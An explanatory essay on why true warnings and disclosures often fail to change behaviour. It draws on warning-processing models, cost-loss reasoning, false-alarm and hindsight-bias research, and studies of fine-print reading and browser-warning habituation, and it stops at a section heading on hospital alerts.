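# Disclosure without behaviour change: why accurate warnings and confessions often go unacted on

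## The steps between a true warning and a changed act

People who receive an accurate warning often carry on as before. A household hears a flood alert and stays put, or a client learns that an adviser earns money from a sale and buys anyway. Ergonomists have studied this problem in product labels and machine signs, disaster researchers in hurricane and evacuation notices, and social psychologists in people who witness an emergency and do nothing. All three fields have reached much the same conclusion, that a person moves from information to action in steps and can stop at any of them.

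A *disclosure* is a true statement that gives its recipient information bearing on a decision, such as the calorie count beside a dish on a menu. A *warning* is a disclosure that a harm may follow unless someone acts, such as a neighbour's remark that the bottom stair is rotten and will soon give way. A *confession* is a disclosure of the speaker's own fault, conflict of interest or harmful intention. For example, a financial adviser might tell a client that she earns commission on the fund she recommends. The *recipient* is the person or body that gets the disclosure and could act on it. When a tenant writes to a housing association about a broken fire door, the association is the recipient, although in practice the letter goes to one employee.

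A disclosure is *actionable* if the recipient can tell from it what to do, when to do it, and that they are the one who should do it. A note through every letterbox in a street that reads "The water goes off at six tonight, so fill your buckets before then" is actionable. If the note read "Residents may experience interruptions to supply", it might be just as true, but residents couldn't tell from it what to do or when.

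### From receipt to act

A disclosure changes what someone does only if they receive it, notice it, understand it, believe it, see that it applies to them, know what to do, accept that doing it is their job, and do it. Real warnings have failed at each of these steps, often for ordinary reasons.

Geography or language can keep a warning from reaching people. Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, mention stretches of the Oregon coast where mountains block the government's weather-radio signal, and a tornado at Saragosa, Texas, where an English-language station broadcast the warnings while the townspeople listened to Spanish-language stations. People can also miss a warning that does reach them because they are attending to something else. Someone assembling a machine, for example, may never look away from it to read the label.

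Many readers don't understand words such as "millirem" and "hypocenter", but people can also misunderstand a warning when they know all the words. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, point out that some people take a 50% probability to mean that the event is almost certain, while others take it to mean that the event is rather unlikely. People who understand a warning may still not believe it, because they tend to go on treating their surroundings as normal despite evidence that they are not. A resident who does believe that a flood is coming may still expect it to stop short of her own street. Lindell and Perry note that people have limited ability to tell whether they live inside a risk area.

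The next difficulty is knowing what to do. Authorities that find contamination in a water supply often advise people to boil their drinking water. Lindell and Perry note that such notices leave out whether people also need boiled water for ice, brushing teeth, rinsing vegetables or washing dishes, and whether chlorine or bottled water would do instead. Even a plain verb can be too vague. Mileti and Peek observe that, to some people, "evacuate" may mean going only as far as the front yard.

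A recipient who knows the right action may consider it someone else's job. Early research on earthquakes attributed the low take-up of household precautions to a belief that the federal government was mostly responsible for dealing with earthquakes. The last step is the act itself, and people may not do what they resolved to do. Some households want to leave but have no car, no safe route or nowhere to go, and families rarely set off until they have found their missing members or agreed on a place to meet.

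A recipient may weigh a true warning and have good reason to carry on, so stopping at one of these steps is not always a mistake. Whether the inaction was reasonable is a separate question from the step at which it began.

### Three models of the path

The eight steps combine three models that researchers built for different situations. The first is the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which Michael Wogalter and colleagues developed for warnings on products and at workplaces. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a version that runs from a source through a channel to a receiver, and then through the receiver's attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation to behaviour. A later version, in Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* (2010), has two attention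 stages. A warning must first attract the receiver's attention and then hold it long enough for the receiver to take in the content. A flashing light can attract a reader who then gives up on the dense paragraph beneath it. The later version also explicitly includes the receiver's personal characteristics and other things in the surroundings, such as poor lighting, competing text on the label and other people.

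C-HIP suits situations in which one party writes the message and can rewrite it, so Wogalter and colleagues break the wording of a warning into four parts: a signal word such as DANGER, a description of the hazard, the consequences of exposure, and instructions for avoiding it. The instructions have to be explicit. A chemical label should state which type of equipment protects the lungs, because a worker who reads only "use personal protective equipment" still has to work out which kind. But the model has no separate stage at which the receiver looks for an action, compares several, or asks whose job it is.

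Lindell and Perry's Protective Action Decision Model (PADM) fills much of that gap. They based it on research into how people respond to environmental hazards and disasters, where the official warning is only one source of information. People may also see a funnel cloud or neighbours packing their cars. Once people have received, heeded and understood such information, their response depends on how they perceive the threat, the available protective actions and the "stakeholders", meaning the authorities, experts, news media, employers and households who might know something or bear some responsibility.

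The person then works through five decisions, each of which Lindell and Perry phrase as a question. The first is "Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to?" and the second is "Do I need to take protective action?" The other three are what can be done, which method is best, and whether it has to happen now. The fourth decision should produce a plan, which for an evacuation means at least a destination, a route and a means of transport. The model places situational impediments and facilitators, such as a missing car or an offer of a lift, between the decision and the behaviour. Wogalter and his colleagues' version of C-HIP has no such stage between motivation and behaviour.

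Mileti and Peek, writing about warnings of a nuclear power plant accident, use a shorter sequence in which people hear, understand, believe, personalise, decide and perform. This sequence gives the clearest reason for treating "applied to oneself" as a separate step from belief. Their list of what a public warning should contain can also be used to check the later steps. A message should state the hazard, the location at risk (so that people can tell whether they are in it), what to do, the time available and the source.

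The third model concerns people who receive no formal warning. Bibb Latané and John Darley, social psychologists who studied bystanders from the 1960s, held that a witness has to make five decisions before helping. *Efficacy of a bystander intervention for preventing dating violence in Brazilian adolescents* lists these as noticing that something is going on, interpreting it correctly, accepting responsibility for helping, deciding what to do, and doing it. The article stresses that the witness may fail to help at each step. *Empowering bystanders*, an article on academic bullying, pairs the steps with typical barriers. For example, distraction stops the witness from noticing, and other people's apparent calm can lead the witness to misinterpret the situation.

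Latané and Darley's model contributes the idea that taking responsibility is a condition the bystander must meet before helping, whereas PADM includes responsibility as one perception among many. Their model covers little about senders, channels or credibility, but it does help correct the common misreading of inaction as indifference. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) asked 65 students what had crossed their minds during a staged seizure. Of these, 26 reported not knowing exactly what was happening, 20 had suspected a fake and 18 had not known what to do.

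The models overlap roughly as follows.

| Step | C-HIP | PADM | Latané and Darley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | Source, channel, delivery | Exposure | – |
| Noticed | Attention switch and maintenance | Attention | Notices the event |
| Understood | Comprehension and memory | Comprehension | Interprets it as an emergency |
| Believed | Beliefs and attitudes | Risk identification | Part of interpretation |
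| Applied to oneself | Beliefs and motivation | Risk assessment | – |
| Action known | Instructions in the message | Search for and assessment of actions | Decides what to do |
| Taken on as one's own job | – | Perceived responsibility for protection | Accepts responsibility |
| Carried out | Behaviour | Implementation, subject to impediments | Acts |

Latané and Darley put responsibility before the choice of action, but the table puts it after. Either order can occur. A parent may feel responsible for a choking child before knowing what to do, while an office worker may know how to report a fault but assume that a colleague has already reported it.

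### Loops and short cuts

Few people go through the steps once, in order. Mileti and Peek describe recipients who restart the sequence with each new piece of information and look for more, usually to confirm what they have heard. In PADM, people who cannot answer one of the main questions with a clear yes or no pause the sequence to look for information, then resume it. During this search they ask what they need to know, where they can find it, and whether they need it now. Confirmation can make people more willing to comply, but it takes time. Lindell and Perry warn that an ambiguous message can keep people alternating between searching and thinking until it is too late to finish the protective action.

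People also skip steps. They may obey an evacuation order immediately, without being told what the danger is, if it comes from a highly credible or powerful source. At the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, more than ten times as many people left as the authorities had advised to leave, and Mileti and Peek report that 83% of those evacuees cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason. They left partly because they did not clearly understand the situation. SIUE's *Bystander Intervention*, a university guide, also cautions that the five bystander stages may not be linear.

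Statistical tests give further reason for caution about the order of the steps. PADM predicts, for example, that experience of a hazard raises the risk people perceive, and that perceived risk then leads them to take precautions. If experience affected precautions only in this way, the link between the two should disappear once researchers hold perceived risk constant. Lindell and Perry report that few studies have tested such chains, and that those which did found that only part of the effect passed through the expected step. They also concede that it is still not entirely clear what motivates people to protect themselves. The evidence supports using the steps as a list of places to look for a fault more than as an account of the order in which people think.

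### Why moderate losses add up

A warning can do fairly well at every step and still change little, as an example with invented numbers shows. A water company finds bacteria in the supply and texts 1,000 households, telling them to boil their water. Suppose the message reaches every phone and every household knows nobody else will boil its water for it. No households are then lost at the receipt and responsibility steps, and six steps remain. Each conditional probability below is the share of households that pass a step, out of those that passed all the earlier ones.

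| Step | Probability | Households left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 0.8 | 800 |
| Understood | 0.9 | 720 |
| Believed | 0.8 | 576 |
| Applied to oneself | 0.7 | 403 |
| Action known | 0.6 | 242 |
| Done | 0.6 | 145 |

The share that acts is the product of the six probabilities:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.145

A majority passes at every step, and yet only about 15% of households boil their water.

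The company has money for one improvement. A louder alert tone that made every household notice the message would raise the first probability from 0.8 to 1 and the result to about 18%, adding 36 households. A clearer instruction covering ice, toothbrushing and vegetables might raise "action known" from 0.6 to 0.9, which would raise the result to about 22%, adding 73 households.

A manager should normally repair the step with the lowest conditional probability first, even if more households drop out at another step. The table could easily lead to the wrong choice, because more households drop out at noticing (200) than at any other step, including "action known" (161). But the 200 who would newly notice the message still have five steps ahead of them, and most would drop out on the way. Raising a step's probability from *p* to *q* multiplies the final result by *q*/*p*, so a perfect repair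 multiplies it by 1/*p*, which is 1.25 for a step at 0.8 and about 1.67 for a step at 0.6.

"Action known" and "done" are the two weakest steps in this example, at 0.6 each. If the company raised both to 0.9, about 33% of households would act. If it instead persuaded every household, with perfect noticing, understanding, belief and personal relevance, but left those last two steps at 0.6, 36% would act and almost two thirds would still drink unboiled water.

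The rule leaves out cost, and spending money on a weak step that nobody can improve makes little sense. It also depends on each repair leaving the other steps unchanged, which is often untrue. Mileti and Peek report that specific messages, including specific advice on what to do, also affect how far people believe a risk applies to them, so a better instruction may improve two steps at once. A louder tone may reach more people but lower the share who believe the message, if the people it newly reaches are those least inclined to believe it.

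A household's failures to act on repeated warnings are seldom independent. If they were, and each text had a 14.5% chance of prompting action, about 27% of households would have acted after two texts. A household that missed the first text may well see the second, but one that could not tell whether to boil water for ice will still not know after an identical message.

### Finding the weakest step

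In practice, the sender of a warning doesn't know the probability of each step, but can estimate it roughly by talking to a few recipients. These questions follow the order of the steps.

1. Did the message reach the recipient? A record that someone sent it does not settle this.
2. Did they notice it, and did they stay with it long enough to take it in?
3. Can they explain in their own words what may happen?
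4. Do they think it is true?
5. Do they expect it to affect them?
6. Can they name the action and the time by which they have to take it?
7. Whose job do they think it is?
8. Did they try, and if so, what got in the way?

The first question that a recipient answers with "no", or answers vaguely, is probably where that recipient stopped. To compare steps, the sender can divide the number of recipients who passed each step by the number who reached it. If 30 of 50 recipients thought the danger applied to them and 12 of those 30 could name the action, the pass rate for "action known" is 40%. Dividing 12 by 50 would wrongly count the 20 recipients who stopped earlier as failures at this step.

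Open questions work better than ones that invite a yes, because most people will agree that they understood a notice but fewer can say what it told them to do. Answers given after the event also need some caution. When Darley and Latané's students ticked very few thoughts on a checklist, the researchers recognised that shame or a blurred memory might have been the cause, though they suspected that most of the students had formed few coherent thoughts at the time. Where the recipient is an organisation, the questions have to go to the particular employees who handled the disclosure, since one of them may have understood it and another may have had the power to act.

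## Deciding whether the recipient should have acted

A person who ignores a true warning and then suffers the harm has not necessarily made a mistake. Acting on a warning costs something, such as a day's lost trade or a night in a motel, and many of the harms people warn about never happen. Whether the recipient should have acted depends on how likely the harm was, given what they knew, what acting would have cost, and how much harm it would have prevented.

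### The cost–loss rule

Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *C* the cost of acting and *L* the loss that acting would avoid. A recipient who acts pays *C* whether or not the harm comes. A recipient who does nothing loses *L* with probability *p*, which is *pL* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when *pL* > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

The fraction *C*/*L* is the cost–loss ratio. A shopkeeper who can spend £200 on sandbags to keep £4,000 of stock dry has a ratio of 0.05, and should lay them whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%.

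*L* covers only the part of the loss that acting would prevent. If the sandbags would save only half the stock, *L* falls to £2,000 and the threshold rises to 10%. The rule also uses averages, so it treats one loss of £4,000 as no worse than a hundred losses of £40. If a flood would bankrupt the shopkeeper, they have good reason to act at a lower probability than the rule gives.

### What a warning does to the probability

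Most warnings come without a value for *p*. The recipient has to use Bayes' rule to work it out from how common the harm is and how reliable the source has been. Suppose a harm occurs on 1% of occasions, and a warning sounds on 90% of those and on 5% of the rest. The counts over 10,000 occasions are as follows.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No harm | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
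| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Harm follows 90 of the 585 warnings. In the form of Bayes' rule:

P(harm given warning) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.154

The warning raises the probability of harm from 1% to about 15%, so acting on it is worthwhile for a recipient with a cost–loss ratio of 0.10 but not for one with a ratio of 0.20. If the loss is £10,000, acting on all 585 warnings avoids £900,000 of losses. This costs the first recipient £585,000, at £1,000 a time, and the second £1,170,000, at £2,000 a time. The second recipient is therefore right to ignore each warning, even though harm will follow 90 of them.

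The other 495 warnings are *false alarms*, meaning warnings that are not followed by the harm. A false alarm can still be true, because the sender claimed only that harm might follow. In this example, only 5% of harmless occasions produce a warning, but 85% of all warnings are false alarms because harmless occasions outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. Meteorologists call the percentage of warnings that are false alarms the *false alarm ratio*. For tornado warnings in the United States, it was 76% in 2003, according to *False alarms and close calls*, an article on how the National Weather Service measures accuracy.

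A sender can lower the ratio by warning less readily, but will then miss more harms. If the sender in the example demanded stronger evidence, it might warn on 70% of harmful occasions and 2% of harmless ones. Each warning would then mean a 26% chance of harm, which is enough to justify acting at a ratio of 0.20. But 30 of every 100 harms would come without a warning, up from 10. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American tornado forecasters raised their threshold for warning, which made them more likely to miss a storm.

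### Whether false alarms make people stop responding

Many forecasters fear that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The cost–loss rule would justify some loss of response. Several false alarms might lower a recipient's estimate of the chance of harm following a warning from 30% to 15%. A recipient with a cost–loss ratio of 0.20 should then stop acting on warnings, while one with a ratio of 0.05 should keep acting.

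The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect of false alarms by threatening volunteers with a shock. In one design, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. False alarms affected both fear and protective behaviour, and Breznitz then put participants under time pressure to try to separate the two effects. In other experiments in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), he varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, and tried to restore credibility by explaining why an alarm had been false.

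LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used a more everyday task. Over a series of trials, participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid, then decided whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice. The researchers controlled how many false alarms each participant encountered. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports 354 participants and describes the cry-wolf effect as significant but moderate. Participants trusted and followed the advice more when it came with a probability.

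*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) nevertheless cites this experiment as evidence against a false-alarm effect, because lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Both readings can be right, since more false alarms than usual may reduce compliance even if fewer than usual don't increase it.

Two other experiments offer evidence on whether probabilities help. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes a game built on the cost–loss rule, in which some forecasts told players what to do and others gave probabilities. Players were more likely to take the protective action when given probabilities. Outright advice to take it sounded more certain than it was, so false alarms undermined it more. Forecasts that combined a recommendation with a probability had most of the benefits of both. But false alarms can still do harm when forecasts are probabilistic. In *Weathering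 Climate Change*, farmers received probabilistic weather forecasts in games that paid them for good decisions. Those who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecasting service.

Results from outside the laboratory are more divided. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 that struck areas with different false alarm ratios. Holding other recorded factors constant, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. Longer warning times had an effect of about the same size, so they doubted that forecasters could reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer storms, or the reverse. However, casualty counts don't show whether anyone heard a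 warning or took shelter.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 residents within about a month of 17 tornadoes and tornado warnings and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The regression coefficient implies that the odds of acting were about 18% lower where the ratio was ten percentage points higher. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about this result, and the design gives further reasons for it. Only 11% of the numbers yielded an interview, and the 804 people lived in 17 places, so the analysis compares only 17 false alarm ratios. Other differences between those places could partly explain why people responded differently.

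Lim and colleagues found no such link in four online surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States in 2016. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, the region may be a poor place to look for an effect, because few participants were likely to be used to reliable warnings. The average county ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been a false alarm. Trainor and colleagues also cite earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found little or no effect.

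Australian research on bushfires suggests that warning fatigue depends on the type of hazard. Mackie (2013), in *Warning Fatigue*, studied people who become cynical, apathetic and tired of warnings about disasters that do not come. A summary of her work, Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth*, reports that fatigue reduced residents' attention to warnings and affected how they responded. To the researchers' surprise, fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and then fell. They linked this to unofficial warnings, such as winter news reports about the coming season, which residents had heard before the fire agencies issued their own. Mackie argued that earlier studies had dismissed warning fatigue because they looked at disasters that strike quickly. A tornado warning may give people minutes, whereas talk of a bad fire season can go on for months.

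Laboratory and field results probably differ for several reasons. Participants in an experiment can see whether each warning came true, but nobody officially tells the public that a tornado warning was a false alarm, and people's own impressions are often inaccurate. About 65% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official ratio in most of those areas was above 50%. Interviewees also disagreed about what a false alarm is. For 41% it meant a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, and for 35% it meant a warning issued without good cause.

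The burden of acting differs too. Salting a town's roads is expensive enough that a small change in probability can reverse the decision. Going to an inside room for a quarter of an hour is a very small burden compared with being killed, so even an 87% false alarm ratio may leave the probability above the threshold for acting. Residents of mobile homes are officially advised to find shelter elsewhere, which is harder, so a lower false alarm ratio could be enough to change their decision.

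The experiments are good evidence that false alarms reduce response when people see every outcome and acting has a noticeable downside. It is still unclear whether this happens with tornado warnings. Someone reviewing an ignored warning should therefore ask the recipient about earlier false alarms before assuming that they caused the inaction.

### Judging the decision after the harm

Someone reviewing an ignored warning nearly always knows that the harm happened. Knowing this makes the harm seem more probable than it was and the warning stand out from everything else the recipient had to read that week.

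In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States. She distinguished signals, which pointed to the coming attack, from noise, which pointed elsewhere. She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, but before the attack other evidence suggested that Japan would move south or into Siberia. Several government agencies each held some of the signals, but nobody at the centre had put them together, and bureaucracy and secrecy kept some of them from people who could have used them.

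The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested the idea in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper. He gave students 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing which had occurred. Four other groups read the same account, each with a different outcome presented as the true one. Among English-speaking students, those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across six versions of the experiment, adding an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

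Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected how they judged the evidence. According to the account, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who didn't know the outcome rated the relevance of this detail 4.3 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the British had won rated it 5.8. A reviewer may likewise give undue weight to a memo or a gauge reading because it fits what happened later.

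Asking people to set the outcome aside hardly helped. In Fischhoff's second experiment, students had to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, he asked students to guess the answers of others who didn't know the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. This task is close to what an inquiry does when it asks what a manager should have foreseen.

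This tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was is called *hindsight bias*, and Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 scholarly papers on it. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online replication record, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect (a standardised difference of 0.60), and two failures. In one of the failures, a preregistered Brazilian study of 431 people published as *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons. The bias has appeared in many other settings, so a reviewer should still guard against it, but the 10.8-point figure doesn't show how large it will be in a particular inquiry.

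Fischhoff also accepted that reviewers can learn from an outcome. If a type of alarm that everyone considered harmless precedes an explosion, later recipients should treat it as more dangerous. The mistake is to judge the first recipient by this new estimate of the danger.

This does not excuse everyone who ignores a warning. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) modelled how an analyst before Pearl Harbor would update the probability of an attack as each signal arrived. They concluded that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misinterpreted. They accept that each possible attack was fairly improbable, but argue that the consequences were grave enough for such calculations to have been useful to commanders. This follows from the cost–loss rule, since a 3% chance of attack justifies a precaution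 that costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent. However, they chose their signals knowing that the attack had happened, so hindsight may have influenced their analysis.

Wohlstetter's argument is also much weaker when there was little noise. Sometimes a qualified person tells the right manager exactly what may fail and asks for a specific action, as engineers did before the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The manager then doesn't have to search for the signal, and the remaining dispute is over the probability of failure and the consequences of delay.

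### A test that leaves out the outcome

To judge the recipient fairly, a reviewer first identifies the last moment at which acting would have worked. The reviewer then lists what the recipient had received by then, including reassuring reports and warnings about other dangers, but not reports that only a colleague had received. Next, the reviewer estimates the probability of harm from earlier warnings of the same kind, including those where no harm followed, and compares it with the cost–loss ratio of each action the recipient could have taken.

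Suppose that a night supervisor at a dairy sees an overheating alarm on a cold-store compressor and carries on working. The compressor fails and £60,000 of stock spoils. She had read in the log that three of the 50 earlier alarms of this type came before a failure, a probability of 6%. Moving the stock to another store would have cost £6,000 and saved all of it. The ratio of cost to loss avoided is 0.10, which is higher than the probability of failure, so she was right not to move it. But she could also have called out an engineer for £150. If the engineer would have prevented half of such failures, the average loss avoided per failure is £30,000 and the ratio is 0.005, which is lower than the probability, so she should have called one.

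Three failures in 50 alarms is little evidence, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Calling the engineer is worth the cost across that whole range, but moving the stock is worth it only near the top, so a reviewer who blamed her for not moving it would need to point to something else she knew at the time. Across all 50 earlier alarms, calling the engineer every time would have cost £7,500 and saved about £90,000, while moving the stock every time would have cost £300,000 and saved £180,000.

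Preferably, someone other than the reviewer should estimate the probability. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. The dairy could choose a supervisor from another site who hasn't heard about the failure. It could give her the record up to the moment of the alarm, mixed in with records of several alarms that no failure followed, and ask what she would have done in each case.

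## Getting a warning noticed and read

The dairy supervisor saw her alarm, but many recipients never look at a disclosure that has reached them, or glance at it and move on. It may be too long to read in the time anyone would give it, arrive among dozens of others, or come when the recipient is halfway through a task and wants to finish. Repetition makes this worse because of *habituation*, psychologists' term for people paying less attention to a signal the more often they meet it, whether or not it is true. Someone who moves next to a railway line soon stops noticing the trains, although every train is real. Habituation differs from the loss of trust that false alarms can cause, though both can affect the same warning.

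The most precise evidence comes from computers, which can record whether someone opened a page, how long they stayed and what they clicked.

### Fine print

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, the contract that governs how buyers may use the software.

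An earlier version of the study, by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), gives more detail on a slightly smaller sample. The data came from American households that let a research company record every web page they visited in January 2007. The researchers chose software retailers that posted their licences online but did not make shoppers agree to them at checkout. Of 120,545 visits to these retailers, 55 included opening a licence for at least a second. The median time on the licence was 29 seconds, enough to read about 120 to 145 words, and the average licence had 2,277. Many visitors to the retailers may not have intended to buy anything, but only five of the 5,509 visits in which a shopper started to pay included a look at the licence.

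Some legal economists argue that low readership need not matter. If sellers cannot tell which customers read the contract, and enough of them do, sellers must offer everyone fair terms or lose the readers. Bakos and colleagues estimated how many readers this would take. Suppose that including technical support costs a seller 20% of the software's price, and that every reader would refuse to buy without it. Leaving it out would save the seller that 20% on each sale but lose every sale to a reader. The seller therefore gains by including support only if more than 20% of customers read the contract, which is about 200 times the actual share.

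Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011) found that requiring shoppers to agree explicitly to a licence made them only about 0.36 percent more likely to view it. A related Marotta-Wurgler paper, *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that even people who read a licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the terms were.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network, to test what they would agree to without reading. The privacy policy takes about half an hour to read, but 74% accepted it without opening it, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone then had to go through the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the US National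 Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Of the participants, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed these clauses.

In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, a group that tends to report more concern about online privacy. Of these participants, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ". Some may have seen the clause and taken it for a joke, and they had been told in the invitation that their account could be deleted afterwards. The reading times are therefore stronger evidence than the acceptance rates. Participants spent about 70 seconds on the privacy policy if they opened it, and 81 seconds on the terms.

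Reading every disclosure would be a poor use of most people's time. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, measured the policies and terms of 70 digital services and found that 57 of them would take an hour or more to read. Those of TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, ran to 123,049 words, which would take about ten hours to read. Under the cost–loss rule, a customer who cannot negotiate the terms and expects little harm from them is usually right to skip them.

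People read more of a text when it is short and placed directly in front of them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment in which almost 80% of 64 participants agreed to a policy without clicking the link to it. Another group was shown the 451-word policy itself and spent close to a minute on it, about half the time it takes to read. The NameDrop participants who opened a privacy policy of nearly 8,000 words spent only slightly longer on it. A sender could reasonably plan for about a minute of a willing reader's attention, which is enough for some 250 words.

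### Warnings that interrupt

A browser's security warning fills the screen and stops the user from continuing, whereas a shopper can ignore a licence. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25.4 million such warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed between late April and early July 2013. The table shows the share that users dismissed to continue to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
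|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may install harmful software) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may try to trick the user) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser cannot verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings in five of the six categories. The users had all agreed to share data with the browser's maker, and the Firefox SSL figure comes from a small sample on pre-release versions, so the exact rates may not hold for everyone. But people heeded warnings much more often than earlier laboratory studies had suggested. In one of those studies, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through an SSL warning, and only one could later describe its content to the researchers. In another, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, for example because they felt safe there.

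Users dismissed Chrome's SSL warning far more often than the other warnings. Akhawe and Felt doubted that the number of clicks required explained this. Dismissing the SSL warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox, but the malware and phishing warnings took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, and Chrome users still dismissed those more often than Firefox users did.

The browsers' handling of repeat visits is a better explanation. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, but Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one suspect site after a warning but continues to another on nine visits. Firefox would record one dismissal out of two warnings, or 50%, while Chrome would record nine out of ten, or 90%, for the same behaviour. Chrome also refused to let users continue to some important sites, such as PayPal, when a certificate failed. This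 kept warnings that users would probably have heeded out of the count, and could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

Chrome users may also have become habituated. The most common SSL error caused 56% of the warnings, and users dismissed those warnings 82% of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 18%, and users dismissed those warnings less often (57% of the time) and more slowly (half within 2.7 seconds). This pattern fits habituation but does not prove it, because many SSL warnings are caused by badly configured but harmless websites, and users may have had good reason to dismiss the familiar ones quickly.

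### How fast attention falls

Brain imaging can distinguish paying less attention to a warning from making a reasoned decision to ignore it. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after the second exposure to a warning and fell further with later ones. *Polymorphic* warnings, which change their appearance, held attention better.

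That study covered a single session. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, followed 15 people through a working week. Each person lay in a scanner at the same time every day and looked at 40 computer warnings, four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same. The others changed between showings, appearing with a symbol, a red background or one of two animations. The researchers also included pictures that participants had not seen before, to distinguish habituation from tiredness. Brain activity and eye movements both showed attention falling within each session and across the week, with only partial recovery overnight. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly.

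Less attention does not necessarily mean less compliance, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 102 students. Every weekday for three weeks, the students downloaded three apps from an online store to their own phones and ranked them. Before each download, the store listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students not to install any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before they started. They did not know that the researchers ran the store and had made sure the apps were safe.

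At the start, students in both groups rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and to 76% among those whose warnings changed in appearance. These declines occurred even though the students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

Habituation may not explain the whole fall. No student lost photos or money by installing a forbidden app, so some may have learned that ignoring the warning did no harm. But both groups could have learned this, so it does not easily explain the 21-point difference between them. The students also had to find three apps a day to earn course credit, which gave them a reason to hurry.

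### Alerts in hospitals

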